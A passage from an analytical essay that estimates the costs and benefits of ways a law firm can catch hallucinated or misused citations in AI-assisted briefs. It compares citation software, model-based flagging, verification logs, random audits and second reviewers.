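Audits are more likely to cause resentment. Nobody seems to have estimated what this costs in AI review, but the firm can work out how much it could afford. On the earlier assumptions, audits cost $209,000 a year, including the extra checking, and prevent $270,000 of losses, a net saving of $61,000. If they drive out one lawyer who costs more than that to replace, the firm loses money on audits that year.

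### Combining the designs

Running citation software first changes these calculations, because it takes very little time or money. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) presents a free tool that took at most 35 seconds to check the references in each of 100 scientific papers. If similar software removed 180 of the law firm's 200 hallucinated citations, the remaining 20 would make up 1 in 2,000 citations, far below Deming's threshold. Looking for them by hand would no longer justify a five-minute check. The lawyers would have to find enough invented quotations and misused sources to justify their reading.

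AI models can also help find misused sources, provided they don't raise too many false alarms. In Verma's test on legal briefs, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 54% of the wrong page numbers and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the sound citations. If it did equally well on 200 misused sources in the firm's briefs, lawyers would have to re-read about 2,260 flagged citations, which would take 188 hours. Even if they recognised only 30% of the real errors among those citations, they would spend about six hours per error found, far less than with any of the four designs. GPT-4o caught 80% of the errors but flagged half of the sound citations, so lawyers would have to spend about 1,700 hours re-reading.

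These figures are probably optimistic, because a changed page number is a simpler error than a persuasive misreading. Liu and colleagues planted a wider range of errors. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of them, but only 40.8% of its alarms were correct, even though about a quarter of the citations in the test material contained errors. In ordinary briefs, where errors are much rarer, a smaller share of alarms would be correct, and lawyers might dismiss alarms without checking them.

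A log also makes audits faster. If an auditor can re-check a logged citation in one minute, auditing 59 briefs takes 39 hours instead of 197. At 3.6 minutes per citation, which reflects the saving Irons and colleagues measured, it takes 142 hours. Either way, the audit saves less time than the 667 hours spent on the log, so most of the log's benefit has to come from making lawyers check more. The log also helps anyone who uses the brief later. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about research papers, where an author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to redo the work.

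Assume also that a log and audits together raise true checking to 95%. Then 29 errors get through, about as few as with a second reviewer on every brief. The combination takes 1,540 to 1,640 extra hours, depending on how much the log speeds up the audits, compared with 3,333 for the second reviewer. Stopping each further error takes 34 to 36 hours, which is more than with audits alone, so the combination suits a firm whose errors are expensive.

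The firm could then reserve the second reviewer for the citations that matter most. Having a colleague independently check four citations in each brief takes 333 hours a year. If the 29 remaining errors are spread evenly, those citations contain about three of them, and the colleague catches fewer than two. Each error caught costs about $57,000. That may be a fair price if the whole case depends on the citation, but not if it supports a minor point.

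The second reviewer is much better value if the firm can guess where the errors are. If the four chosen citations in each brief contain half of the remaining errors, the cost of stopping each error falls to about $11,500, or 38 hours of work. The first lawyer could mark in the log any case that was hard to interpret, and the software could add the citations it flagged. The firm would still need random audits to check whether the lawyers and the software were marking the right citations.
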